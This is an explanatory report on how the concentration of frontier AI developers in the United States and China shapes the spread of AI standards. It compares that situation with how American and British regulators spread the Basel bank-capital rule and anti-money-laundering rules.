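# Home-state control of frontier AI developers and the spread of AI standards

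## What is a home jurisdiction, and how can it shape AI standards?

Most of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have their headquarters in the United States or China. People in nearly every other country use those models, and many of their governments want a say in how developers test and release them. An AI standard is a common rule for how developers should do this, such as checking a new model for dangerous abilities before selling it. Governments, international bodies and companies have all written such rules. How widely a rule spreads depends a good deal on which governments have legal power over the developers and what kind of power they have.

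International finance is the usual precedent. New York and London dominated cross-border banking for decades, and the 1988 Basel accord on bank capital, which American and British regulators did much to shape, spread well beyond the countries that negotiated it. AI is also concentrated in two centres, the United States and China. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar": in 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. By May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance, and China had 15 percent.

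### Developers, home states and host states

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. One example is OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. California's lawmakers defined the term by computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. Under Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 state law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties.

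That threshold already misses some capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a disclosure by Anthropic, another San Francisco developer, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Capability is a better measure, but it is harder to write into a statute. California's law at least provides for a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

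A firm's home jurisdiction, or home state, is the state where it is headquartered and whose law can apply to its staff, assets and exports. OpenAI's is the United States, and DeepSeek's is China. In a federation, the home jurisdiction can have two layers. OpenAI, for example, is subject to both California law and US federal law. A host jurisdiction is a state where a firm based elsewhere sells or operates, and it can set conditions for doing so. When a hospital in Brazil pays OpenAI for access to a model, Brazil is the host.

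A country can be both home and host. The United States is home to OpenAI and host to DeepSeek when Americans use its app. But most countries are only hosts, and a host's jurisdiction over a developer is much weaker than a home's. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, is a natural starting point for AI rules because its members have "clear jurisdiction over the entities involved". That is plainly true of the United States, but Italy has only a host's jurisdiction over OpenAI.

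### Soft-law standards

A soft-law standard is an agreed international rule that is not legally binding until states write it into their own law. An example is the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, from late 2023. According to Kerry and colleagues, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the main developers, which became the basis for the G7 text. A "Friends Group" of 49 governments outside the G7 then formed to support the code, and in 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, finished designing a system for companies to report on how they apply it. This all happened quickly, but supporting the code commits governments to much less than enacting it would.

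Finance has relied on soft law for longer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (BCBS) is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, with 45 members from 28 jurisdictions according to *International organizations*, by the Polish financial regulator KNF. It writes the main global standards for keeping banks sound, such as how much capital a bank must hold. Under the BCBS's *Charter*, the committee has no supranational authority and its decisions "do not have legal force". Members decide by consensus, promise to apply the standards at home by a set date, and submit to reviews of whether they did. A bank has to obey a Basel standard only once its own authorities have turned it into a local rule. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers the whole financial system and coordinates the bodies that write standards for its parts, including the Basel Committee. The FSB says it brings together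 finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries plus Hong Kong, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. Its members also commit to implement agreed standards and undergo peer review, but the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) creates no legal rights or obligations.

### The levers

A home state can act first, because it can reach a developer before there is anything to sell. Its most direct lever is to order conduct at headquarters. California's statute, in the text that AGORA holds, is a working example. A large frontier developer must:

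- write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which has to describe how it takes account of international standards, among other things;
- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessments, no later than the day it releases the model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, by default every three months;
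- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The statute backs these duties with civil penalties but does not require a model to pass any test. The duty on internal use still matters, because a host state has almost no control over a model used only inside a company in another country. The clause on international standards gives soft law limited legal force. A developer need not adopt any given standard, but it must publicly explain how it approaches such standards and then follow what it wrote.

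A government can also inspect a model, its test results or the developer's security arrangements, either by requiring access or by requesting it. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, the US executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to covered frontier models for 30 days before release, and it expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can therefore stop granting access if they no longer find it worthwhile. The US government can also issue mandatory orders, as it did to Anthropic in the same month.

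The home state can also impose export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreigners. The developer applies, and an official grants the licence, refuses it or attaches conditions. An export control on a model directly affects foreign customers but not domestic ones.

A host state can set conditions that a foreign developer must meet before offering a model there, fine the developer for breaking them, and, as a last resort, ban the product. For example, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes how the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act required sellers of "high-risk" systems to show that they met a list of requirements before marketing them in the EU. The worst breaches would have carried fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. However large the fines, the most a host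 state can get out of a foreign firm is roughly the value of its market to that firm, because past that point the firm can leave. A home state faces a similar limit if a company is willing to move its headquarters, but moving thousands of staff is harder than blocking a country's users.

A state that supplies advanced chips or computing power can also put pressure on a foreign developer by withholding them, even if it is neither the developer's home nor its host. The United States has done this to China by restricting sales of the most powerful processors, with mixed results. Kerry and colleagues note that DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that matched leading American ones on some benchmarks despite the controls. Segal points out that the big AI companies could also cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or regulation.

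### One rule, two paths abroad

Rules spread across borders through de facto diffusion, in which firms apply a rule worldwide whether or not other states enact it, and de jure diffusion, in which other states enact the rule.

Suppose a home state requires developers based there to run a set of safety tests and fix any problems they find before releasing a model. That rule could also affect a mid-sized country that has no developer of its own and whose banks, schools and ministries all rent foreign models.

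On the de facto path, the developer runs the tests because home law requires them, then decides what to sell abroad. Siegmann and Anderljung, writing about EU rules, divide a firm's choice into two decisions: whether to stay in the regulated market and, if so, whether to sell one version everywhere or a compliant version there and another elsewhere. With a home-state rule, the first decision rarely arises unless the developer considers relocating, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the second.

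The cost of the tests doesn't affect that second decision, since the developer must pay it anyway to release the model at home. The developer instead weighs the extra profit from an untested version (from an earlier launch, say, or fewer refusals that annoy customers) against the cost of building and maintaining it. If the repairs require deep changes to how the developer trains the model, a second version means something close to a second training run, and the importing country will almost certainly get the tested model. If the repair is a filter on top of a finished model, the developer can easily switch it off for one country, and that country may get the model without it. If the home state's rule covers release to anyone anywhere, however, the developer cannot lawfully sell an untested version abroad. California's statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party,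 without specifying where that party lives.

So users in the importing country may get a tested model even though their parliament never voted to require testing. This protection is fragile because the country's officials have no right to see the test results, the home state can repeal its testing rule, and a developer from the other home state can still sell an untested model to the importing country's government.

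Developers can also start the process without a state. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies each adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a raw model predicts text. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve and described the measure's drawbacks. If companies kept to such a limit, it would affect users in every country at once.

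On the de jure path the importing country passes the testing rule into its own law. Siegmann and Anderljung list four channels through which EU rules get copied, and all four would serve for a home state's rule:

- The country's officials read the home state's law, think it sensible and use it as a blueprint.
- The home state gets the test into an international text, and the country enacts what it signed up to.
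- Developers that already run the tests lobby the country to require them of everybody, so that less careful rivals lose their advantage.
- The home state attaches a condition, such as continued access to its market.

Siegmann and Anderljung call the lobbying channel common for American and Californian rules, but they found it demonstrated for only one EU rule, an environmental management and auditing scheme. This suggests the channel may matter for AI, where American developers would do the lobbying.

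Once the country has its own law, the testing rule binds every seller, including the developer from the other home state, and stays in force if the rule is repealed abroad. But the country now has to enforce the rule with the powers of a host country. That takes regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise, staff and legal powers to write, monitor and enforce a rule, and few importing countries have people who can judge a safety test on a frontier model. A copied law can also have almost no effect. More than a dozen countries modelled laws on the EU's 1985 product liability directive, as Siegmann and Anderljung recount, but the directive led to little litigation even inside the EU.

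### Three powers that are easy to confuse

People who say that a government "controls" AI may mean that it can restrain a developer, deny foreigners the developer's product, or get other states to adopt a rule. A government can have one of these powers without the others.

California can restrain OpenAI, but it cannot run an export-control system, which is a federal matter, and no foreign parliament has to copy its statute. Washington could deny DeepSeek chips but had no authority to tell it how to test its models. Restraint often reaches foreign users through de facto diffusion, as with the tested model above. Denial does not spread a rule by itself; foreigners go without, buy from the other home state, or try to build their own. A home state can threaten denial to win adoption of its rules, but the threat also gives the target a reason to want independence. Segal already sees this desire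 for independence in middle powers such as the EU, India and Japan, though he doubts that they can achieve it.

Getting other states to adopt a rule requires their consent, unlike regulating developers at home. Even the Basel Committee, whose members supervise most of the world's large banks, relies on each member to carry out its commitments domestically. So strong evidence that Washington or Beijing can command its own developers does little to show that either can set a common standard.

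It is still unclear whether control of the frontier developers by a few home states makes common AI standards easier or harder to spread. It is also unclear whether the EU, which has a very large market but few developers near the frontier, can spread them through the pull of its market on firms based elsewhere, which *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes.

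## How does the concentration of AI developers compare with finance in New York and London?

By most measures, the United States and China hold a larger share of AI than the United States and Britain hold of finance. But the United States and China are mainly where the leading AI companies come from, whereas New York and London were places where foreign banks had to do business. A regulator in London could therefore set rules for a German bank's London branch, while a regulator in Washington has much less power over a Chinese AI developer.

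### Finance in 2001 and today

In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), the political scientist Beth Simmons bases her model of how financial rules spread on American and British dominance of finance at the turn of the century. She reports that the dollar was on one side of about 85 percent of the world's currency trades, and that the US stock market made up nearly half of world stock-market value. Since the Basel Committee's founding in 1974, American or British bankers had chaired it for 19 years, and Dutch and Italian bankers for four years each. No German, Swiss, French or Japanese central banker had chaired it.

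None of these figures measures the two countries' combined share of an industry. The dollar's share measures how much of the world's trading uses American currency, but a French bank can buy dollars from a Japanese bank in London. The chairmanships are a sign of influence over what the committee wrote. Britain was not in the top two by stock-market value in 1999, when London's market was worth $3 trillion and Tokyo's $4.5 trillion, according to Simmons.

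A better source for combined shares is the survey of currency trading run every three years by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In the preliminary results of the latest survey, *OTC foreign exchange turnover in April 2025* (2025), the dollar was on one side of 89.2 percent of trades, a higher share than in Simmons's day. Sales desks in Britain handled about 38 percent of the trading and desks in the United States about 19 percent, for a combined 57 percent. Singapore came third with 11.8 percent and Hong Kong fourth with 7 percent. Britain and the United States have a larger combined share, 73 percent, of trading in interest rate derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on future interest rates, according to BIS's *Global FX trading hits $9.6 trillion per day in April 2025* (2025).

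The big banks themselves come from many more places. Every year the Financial Stability Board lists the banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system, and its members make those banks hold extra capital. FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) has 29 names. Sorted by headquarters, they are:

- eight from the United States
- five from China
- four from France
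- three each from Britain and Japan
- two from Canada
- one each from Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland

The list of 25 November 2026 has the same 29 banks, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The United States and Britain are home to 11 of them (38 percent). The top two home states are now the United States and China, which together have 13 (45 percent).

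A plain count gives JPMorgan Chase, the only bank in the highest occupied risk category, the same weight as much smaller banks in the lowest. Of the six banks in the top two occupied categories, three are American, one is British, one is French and one is Chinese. The United States and Britain therefore have four of these six, a much larger share than their 11 of the 29.

### Counting AI models

There is no official list of frontier models. The usual substitute is a database of "notable" models that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), sorts these models by country. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited, so the list includes some models that were never near the frontier.

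The database lists 95 notable models for 2025. The United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea five, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. A model counts for a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a joint American and Chinese model counts for both. The United States and China together therefore had at most 80 of the 95 models, or 84 percent.

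These numbers are not comparable with the forty American and fifteen Chinese models that Segal gives for 2024, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its database. On the updated data, Stanford HAI finds that releases fell in 2025 in every major region, so China did not double its output in a year.

OpenAI released 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, so three companies account for 44 percent of the total. Universities working alone produced one. A home state that wants to restrain the leading developers therefore has only a few companies to deal with.

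### Ownership, place of research and location of chips

A bank can have its headquarters in one country and its trading desks in another, and an AI company can be split in the same way. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where the activity takes place. Swiss-headquartered companies occupy nine positions in the AI supply chain, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither connection alone establishes that a government has control.

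Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind now leads work on Gemini, Google's main family of models. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's research under Google in its tally of organisations. Britain has only one notable model for 2025, so at most one of Google's 12 notable models can have been counted as British.

Counting models by place of research instead would, in the extreme case, move all 12 of Google's models from the United States to Britain. The American total would drop from 50 to 38, Britain would rise to third place, and the combined share of the United States and China would fall from 84 to 72 percent. Those two countries would still be well ahead of all others. The real shift would be smaller, because Google DeepMind also has large research teams in California.

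DeepMind's main home state is the United States, though Britain has more power over it than an ordinary host would. American law applies to Google, which decides where to train DeepMind's models and when to release them. Because DeepMind's London staff and offices are under British law, Britain could order those staff to run a safety test, which Brazil could not require of OpenAI's researchers. But if the order were burdensome enough, Google could move the work to California.

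Using customs records and data on China's own chip production, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72 percent of the computing power from AI chips added since 2022 and China about 10 percent, or 82 percent together. Segal's figures for May 2025, which match those in Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, put the combined share at 90 percent but cover only clusters of AI chips. The difference between the two totals is therefore not evidence that computing power has spread to other countries.

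Counting by owner gives a lower figure for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent. The two countries together must hold more than 76 percent, because these figures leave out other American owners such as CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI.

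The ownership estimate also leaves out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate of these is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (the unit is based on Nvidia's H100 chip), with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the median would add roughly four percentage points to China's 5 percent. China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or adds up their performance. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's import data, gives China about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10 percent of their performance, because China relies more on weaker models of chip.

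The table gives the share of the top two jurisdictions on each of these measures.

| Industry | Measure | Top two | Combined share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Currency trading, by location of desk (April 2025) | Britain 38%, US 19% | 57% | BIS |
| Finance | Interest rate derivatives trading, by location of desk (April 2025) | Britain and US | 73% | BIS |
| Finance | Systemically important banks, by headquarters (2025 and 2026) | US 8, China 5, of 29 | 45% | FSB |
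| AI | Notable models, by authors' institutions (2025) | US 50, China 30, of 95 | at most 84% | Stanford HAI |
| AI | The same, with all of Google's models moved to Britain | US 38, China 30, of 95 | about 72% | Stanford HAI |
| AI | Computing power, by owner (end of 2025) | US at least 71%, China 5% | at least 76% | Epoch AI |
| AI | Computing power, by location (added since 2022) | US 72%, China 10% | 82% | Epoch AI |

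In finance, a country's share depends heavily on how it is measured. Britain has 38 percent of currency trading but only three of the 29 banks, or about 10 percent. In AI, the same two countries are the top two by every measure, and their combined share varies by about ten percentage points.

The United States' share of global AI computing power is about as large as the combined American and British share of global interest rate derivatives trading.

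### A marketplace and a home of producers

Britain's 38 percent is so much larger than its share of banks because foreign banks trade there. The BIS assigns each trade to the country where the sales desk is, whoever owns the desk. If Deutsche Bank sells dollars to a Swedish pension fund from an office in London, the trade counts as British. Currency trading in Britain averaged $4,745 billion a day in April 2025 (Bank of England, 2025), more than British banks could plausibly produce by trading among themselves.

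Finance was similarly concentrated when Simmons was writing. London had more than 550 international banks and 170 global securities houses. The world's biggest foreign banks kept more of their assets in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, and the number of foreign companies on the New York Stock Exchange had quadrupled since 1992, to 400. Banks in the two countries also sent or received nearly half of the payment messages among the G10, a group of rich countries with large financial systems. Simmons points out that this gave American and British regulators jurisdiction over institutions and networks that mattered to the whole financial system.

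The United States and Britain were home states to their own banks and host states to nearly everyone else's, and a large international bank could hardly do without access to either country. A bank that disliked a rule in New York could close its branch there, but it would then have had trouble serving customers who needed dollars, including those in its own country. Because most large banks had offices in both New York and London, American and British regulators often had authority over the same firms.

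An AI developer has no comparable need to be in the United States or China. DeepSeek can train a model in China and offer it to a company in Indonesia without an office, a licence or servers in the United States. If the US government banned DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek would lose its American users, but its Indonesian customer would be unaffected. A US rule for developers based in the United States applies to OpenAI but not to DeepSeek, and the reverse is true of a Chinese rule for Chinese developers.

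The 84 percent figure for notable models combines two groups of companies under two governments, and neither government can direct the other's group. A common standard for all these models would need Washington and Beijing to agree. For one government acting alone, the relevant number is its own group's total, either 50 or 30 models.

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to the London market. Developers often rent it from American cloud companies, even when they are based elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these machines remotely. A French or Emirati developer brings part of its work under American law by training its model on a rented cluster in Texas, much as a German bank did by opening a branch in New York.

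But the comparison has limits. An international bank needs dollars every day, while a developer that has already bought its chips can keep using them if relations with the supplier break down. The chip supply also depends on companies in more than one country. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, but according to Stanford HAI, TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip. And a government that controls computing power can mainly deny access to it. To use that control to impose a testing rule on foreign developers, the government would have to make access conditional on the tests and then find out whether the developers had run them.

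A home state's control also depends on how a developer releases a model. Customers reached 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a connection to software that the developer runs on its own or rented servers. The developer can later change such a model or cut off a customer, and its home state can order it to do so. The next most common method was to release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to use and modify. Once other people have copies, the home state can no longer recall the model, even if it can control the next release. Financial regulators rarely faced this problem, because foreign banks could not copy the New York dollar market and operate it in their own countries.

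### Is concentration rising or falling?

The evidence on computing power mostly points to rising concentration and a growing American lead. The United States has received 72 percent of new AI computing power since 2022, and one source puts its share at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the share held by the five big American owners rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, while the share held by Chinese companies fell.

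China's own chip industry is unlikely to reverse this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

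The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power today, but their share could become much larger within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole.

The case for falling concentration rests on how good the models are. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index*, and in March 2026 Anthropic's top model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its best Chinese rival. That is a small lead for a country with about seven times as much computing power. Part of the reason may be that good models need less computing than people assumed, as Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests. Stanford HAI gives another example in OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which did about as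 well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4 with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. (It comes from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, so even this example is American.)

The United States is also attracting fewer AI researchers and developers. Stanford HAI finds that the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. The country still has more of them than any other, so the effect on its companies may take years to appear. Meanwhile, more governments are paying for "sovereign AI", meaning chips, data centres and models under national control.

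These trends are compatible. China has nearly caught up in the quality of its best model, but it has fallen further behind in computing power and remains far behind in sales. Its six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. A stronger China does not reduce the combined share of the United States and China, however. That share would fall only if developers in other countries caught up, and there is little sign of that. South Korea had five notable models, the most of any country outside the top two, and all of Europe had two. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated computing behind the models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

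Financial trading has stayed in the same centres even as more of the biggest banks are based elsewhere. Four Chinese banks joined the list of systemically important banks between 2011 and 2015 and a fifth in 2023, and in 2025 Industrial and Commercial Bank of China became the first Chinese bank to reach the third-highest risk category, according to 第一财经. Yet the dollar's share of currency trading rose over the same period. The British and American shares of that trading hardly changed between 2022 and 2025, although Singapore's grew. London could remain a financial centre with few of the world's largest banks based there, as long as foreign banks kept coming. The United States can't count on the same in AI models, because if the best developers were one day Chinese or Korean, little would oblige them to bring their business to California.

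## How did New York and London spread their banking rules?

American and British regulators spread their capital rule for banks mainly by agreeing on it with each other. Once the two largest banking centres had a common rule, foreign banks had to take it seriously if they wanted to do business there and look safe to lenders. By 1994, most of the world's bank regulators said they had a version of it. But Germany did more to shape the rule than a story of Anglo-American dominance suggests. And when the United States delayed a later set of Basel rules, Britain and the EU delayed parts of them too.

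### Thin capital in American banks

A bank's capital is mostly money from shareholders and profits it has kept, which it does not have to repay. When borrowers default, the losses use up capital before they reach depositors. Banks prefer to hold little capital because the same profit is a higher return on less shareholder money, and because a bank's owners do not bear the full cost if its failure brings down others.

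*Varieties of Regulation* (Prabhakar 2013), an Oxford thesis based partly on interviews with officials, reports that the capital ratios of major American banks fell from 8.1 percent in 1960 to 5.8 percent in 1980. The Latin American debt crisis then reduced them further. In 1983 Congress told each federal bank regulator to set capital requirements, and told the central bank and the Treasury to encourage other governments to strengthen theirs. Congress wrote the law in response to the debt crisis and had internationally active banks in mind. This suggests that the American rule came from that crisis, although Simmons traces it to the failures of savings and loans (American mortgage lenders) in the 1980s.

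American bankers feared that stricter rules at home would help their foreign rivals. Japanese banks held just over 25 percent of the assets of the world's 20 largest banks in 1981 and 70 percent by 1988. Many American bankers attributed the increase to Japan's lower capital requirements and called for a "level playing field".

The United States had three main federal bank regulators. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank, supervised the holding companies that owned most large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervised nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured deposits and supervised many state-chartered banks. In 1985 the three regulators settled on similar flat ratios, including total capital of at least 6 percent of total assets. A flat ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan of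 the same size to a struggling company, and none for guarantees and other promises that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet.

In January 1986 the Fed proposed a further ratio that would weight assets by their risk. The FDIC's chairman objected that regulators should not judge which assets were riskiest, and the American Bankers Association also opposed the plan. Without an agreed American rule, the Fed had only a proposal to take abroad.

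### From a dinner in London to the Basel accord

The Basel Committee had been discussing capital since the 1970s with little result. In March 1984 the Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, asked the G-10 central bank governors to push the work forward, but two years later the committee's members had still not seriously bargained over what should count as capital. On 2 September 1986 Volcker raised the matter directly with Robin Leigh-Pemberton, governor of the Bank of England, over dinner at Leigh-Pemberton's home.

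By early 1987 the two central banks had a bilateral accord with a common definition of capital, risk weights for each class of asset, a way of counting off-balance-sheet promises, and a formula for each bank's capital requirement. According to Prabhakar, the definition of capital differed little from one the committee's secretariat had drafted by mid-1986. The accord mattered more for the pressure it put on everyone else to agree than for its content.

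Other G-10 countries had large banks in New York and London. Simmons writes that, by some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted the framework with minor changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in the two centres. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained that such bilateral deals with non-member countries broke Community law.

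Germany obtained more than "minor changes." German law had the strictest definition of capital in the G-10, counting only shareholders' equity and retained earnings, and it limited a bank's lending to 18 times its capital. American and British banks relied heavily on subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its other debts, and their regulators wanted some of it to count as capital. Because the Basel Committee worked by consensus, Germany could block an agreement.

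At a meeting in Gerzensee, Switzerland, in April 1987, the Americans and British moved towards a stricter definition that European Community countries had been negotiating in Brussels. German officials then won further concessions:

- Equity and disclosed reserves had to make up at least half of a bank's required capital.
- Subordinated debt could not exceed half the amount of that core capital.
- The Pfandbrief, a heavily regulated German mortgage bond, received a low risk weight.

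Japan wanted its banks to count up to 70 percent of the unrealised gains on shares they owned. It got 45 percent.

In autumn 1987, while Germany had still not agreed, the committee's chairman, Peter Cooke of the Bank of England, proposed a minimum ratio of 8 percent. The G-10 central bankers adopted guidelines in December 1987 and gave their banks until 1992 to comply. The final text, issued in 1988, became known as the Basel accord. It was not legally binding, and the committee could not enforce it. German officials never came to like the accord, but they agreed not to block it.

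### Working out the 8 percent

The accord requires a bank to multiply each asset by a risk weight, add up the results and hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of the total. Take a bank with $300 million of assets:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | $100m | 100% | $100m |
| Mortgages | $100m | 50% | $50m |
| Government bonds | $100m | 0% | $0 |
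| Total | $300m | | $150m |

Eight percent of $150 million is $12 million. At least $6 million of that must be core capital. If the bank holds exactly $6 million of core capital, no more than $3 million of the rest can be subordinated debt.

Under the flat American ratio of 1985, the same bank would need 6 percent of $300 million, or $18 million. So the accord was not stricter for every bank. If the bank moved all its money into company loans, it would need $24 million under the accord and still $18 million under the flat ratio. If it held only government bonds, the accord would require no capital.

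This helps explain why the FDIC insisted on keeping a flat ratio alongside the Basel one. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, told Prabhakar that the agency wanted it "to reduce the harm Basel could do". The weights were also crude. A $100 million loan to a healthy manufacturer and one to a company close to bankruptcy both required $8 million of capital, so a bank could take more risk within a category without holding more capital.

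### Countries without a seat

Only a dozen countries belonged to the Basel Committee at the time. Their large international banks complied, and by the end of 1993 they held capital above the minimum, often well above it. The European Community based its own binding directives on the accord.

Countries that took no part in the talks also copied the rule. Simmons cites a BIS survey of 129 countries in 1994. All had some kind of capital requirement, and 92 percent reported using a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Only 23 percent required capital against market risk, which was then a new idea. But 85 percent of the countries outside the G-10 said they intended to adopt the committee's 1995 market-risk amendment.

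Simmons argues that lenders cannot easily see how sound a foreign bank is, so they use its regulator's rules as a clue. Once the big centres had a clear standard, a bank from a country without one looked suspect. Bernard Fraser, governor of Australia's central bank, said in 1995 that such banks risked "being perceived as somewhat inferior institutions". The BIS helped with conferences and training courses, but the main pressure came from the market.

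Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, all caught up in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, set Basel-style targets while they were seeking help from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which raised the standards in its discussions with each of them. Simmons still thinks market pressure mattered far more than political pressure, but the two are hard to separate in these cases because a government that needs an IMF loan also needs to win back private lenders.

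The survey also relied on what regulators reported, and their banks may have acted differently. Simmons allows that the figures may be exaggerated and leaves open how well the Asian centres would carry out their promises. In Indonesia, for example, banks were far short of the capital ratio their supervisors had adopted. The supervisors adopted the 8 percent rule after the crisis but asked for only 4 percent by the end of 1998, and the estimated cost of bringing the banks up to 8 percent was nearly 15 percent of national income. The crisis itself caused some of that shortfall, so it does not prove that Indonesian banks had misreported their capital earlier.

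A bank's ratio could also overstate its strength even if the bank complied in full. Japanese banks met part of their requirement with gains on shares they had not sold, and those gains would shrink if the stock market fell. In the 1980s the committee could enforce its standards only through peer pressure. The IMF and World Bank later began to assess countries against the Basel standards, but Prabhakar concludes that it is still virtually impossible to punish a country for falling short.

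Simmons's explanation gives a reason to expect this problem, because if foreign lenders can't judge a bank from outside, they will also struggle to judge whether its regulator enforces the rules. A country can then get much of the reputational benefit by passing the rule and save money by enforcing it lightly. So the survey is strong evidence that the accord spread as law, but much weaker evidence that it made banks outside the G-10 safer.

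### Simmons's model

Simmons built a general model to explain why some financial rules spread more easily than others. It starts with a dominant centre, a jurisdiction so large in an industry that it sets rules for its own reasons and others must react. In finance the centre is the United States, often with Britain as an ally. Simmons assumes that the centre would lose more by changing its own rule to suit foreigners than by trying to change theirs.

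What happens next depends on two things. One is the incentive to emulate, meaning what other states or their firms gain by copying the rule. This can be negative. If the United States makes banks report large cash deposits, for example, a country that promises secrecy can attract the customers who want to avoid reporting. The other is the negative externality, the harm that the centre suffers when others do not adopt its rule. The more harm it expects, the more it should be willing to spend on pressure. The four combinations give four predictions:

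| Do others gain by copying? | Is the centre harmed if they don't? | Prediction | Simmons's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Markets spread the rule, and an international body helps with information and training | Bank capital |
| No | Yes | The rule spreads only under political pressure, often through a body that monitors and punishes | Money laundering |
| Yes | No | Markets spread the rule without much organisation, and international bodies are weak | Accounting for share offerings |
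| No | No | The rule hardly spreads, and the centre makes little effort | Information sharing between securities regulators |

Bank capital fits the first row fairly well. A badly capitalised foreign bank could pass its losses on to American banks that had lent to it, and foreign regulators had their own reasons to copy the rule.

Rules against money laundering were much harder to spread. In 1986 the United States was the only country that had made laundering a crime. Some estimates put the drug profits moving through the American financial system at up to $100 billion a year, while countries such as Switzerland and Liechtenstein earned money from bank secrecy. In 1988 the United States tried acting alone. Congress told the Treasury to negotiate agreements under which foreign banks would record cash deposits above $10,000, and let the president block access to the American payment system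 for banks that refused. The law achieved little. The Treasury opposed it, and officials feared that foreigners would retaliate or build their own payment systems.

In 1989 the United States and other rich countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) instead. Its members review one another's laws, and the group can publicly criticise or expel them. It also names non-members with seriously inadequate laws and urges banks to avoid them. Turkey changed its law under this pressure. By 2001 almost all industrialised countries had agreed that money laundering should be a crime, but few had copied the American reporting rule, and laundering was still legal in much of Asia. The United States could make other countries act, but only in part and with considerable effort.

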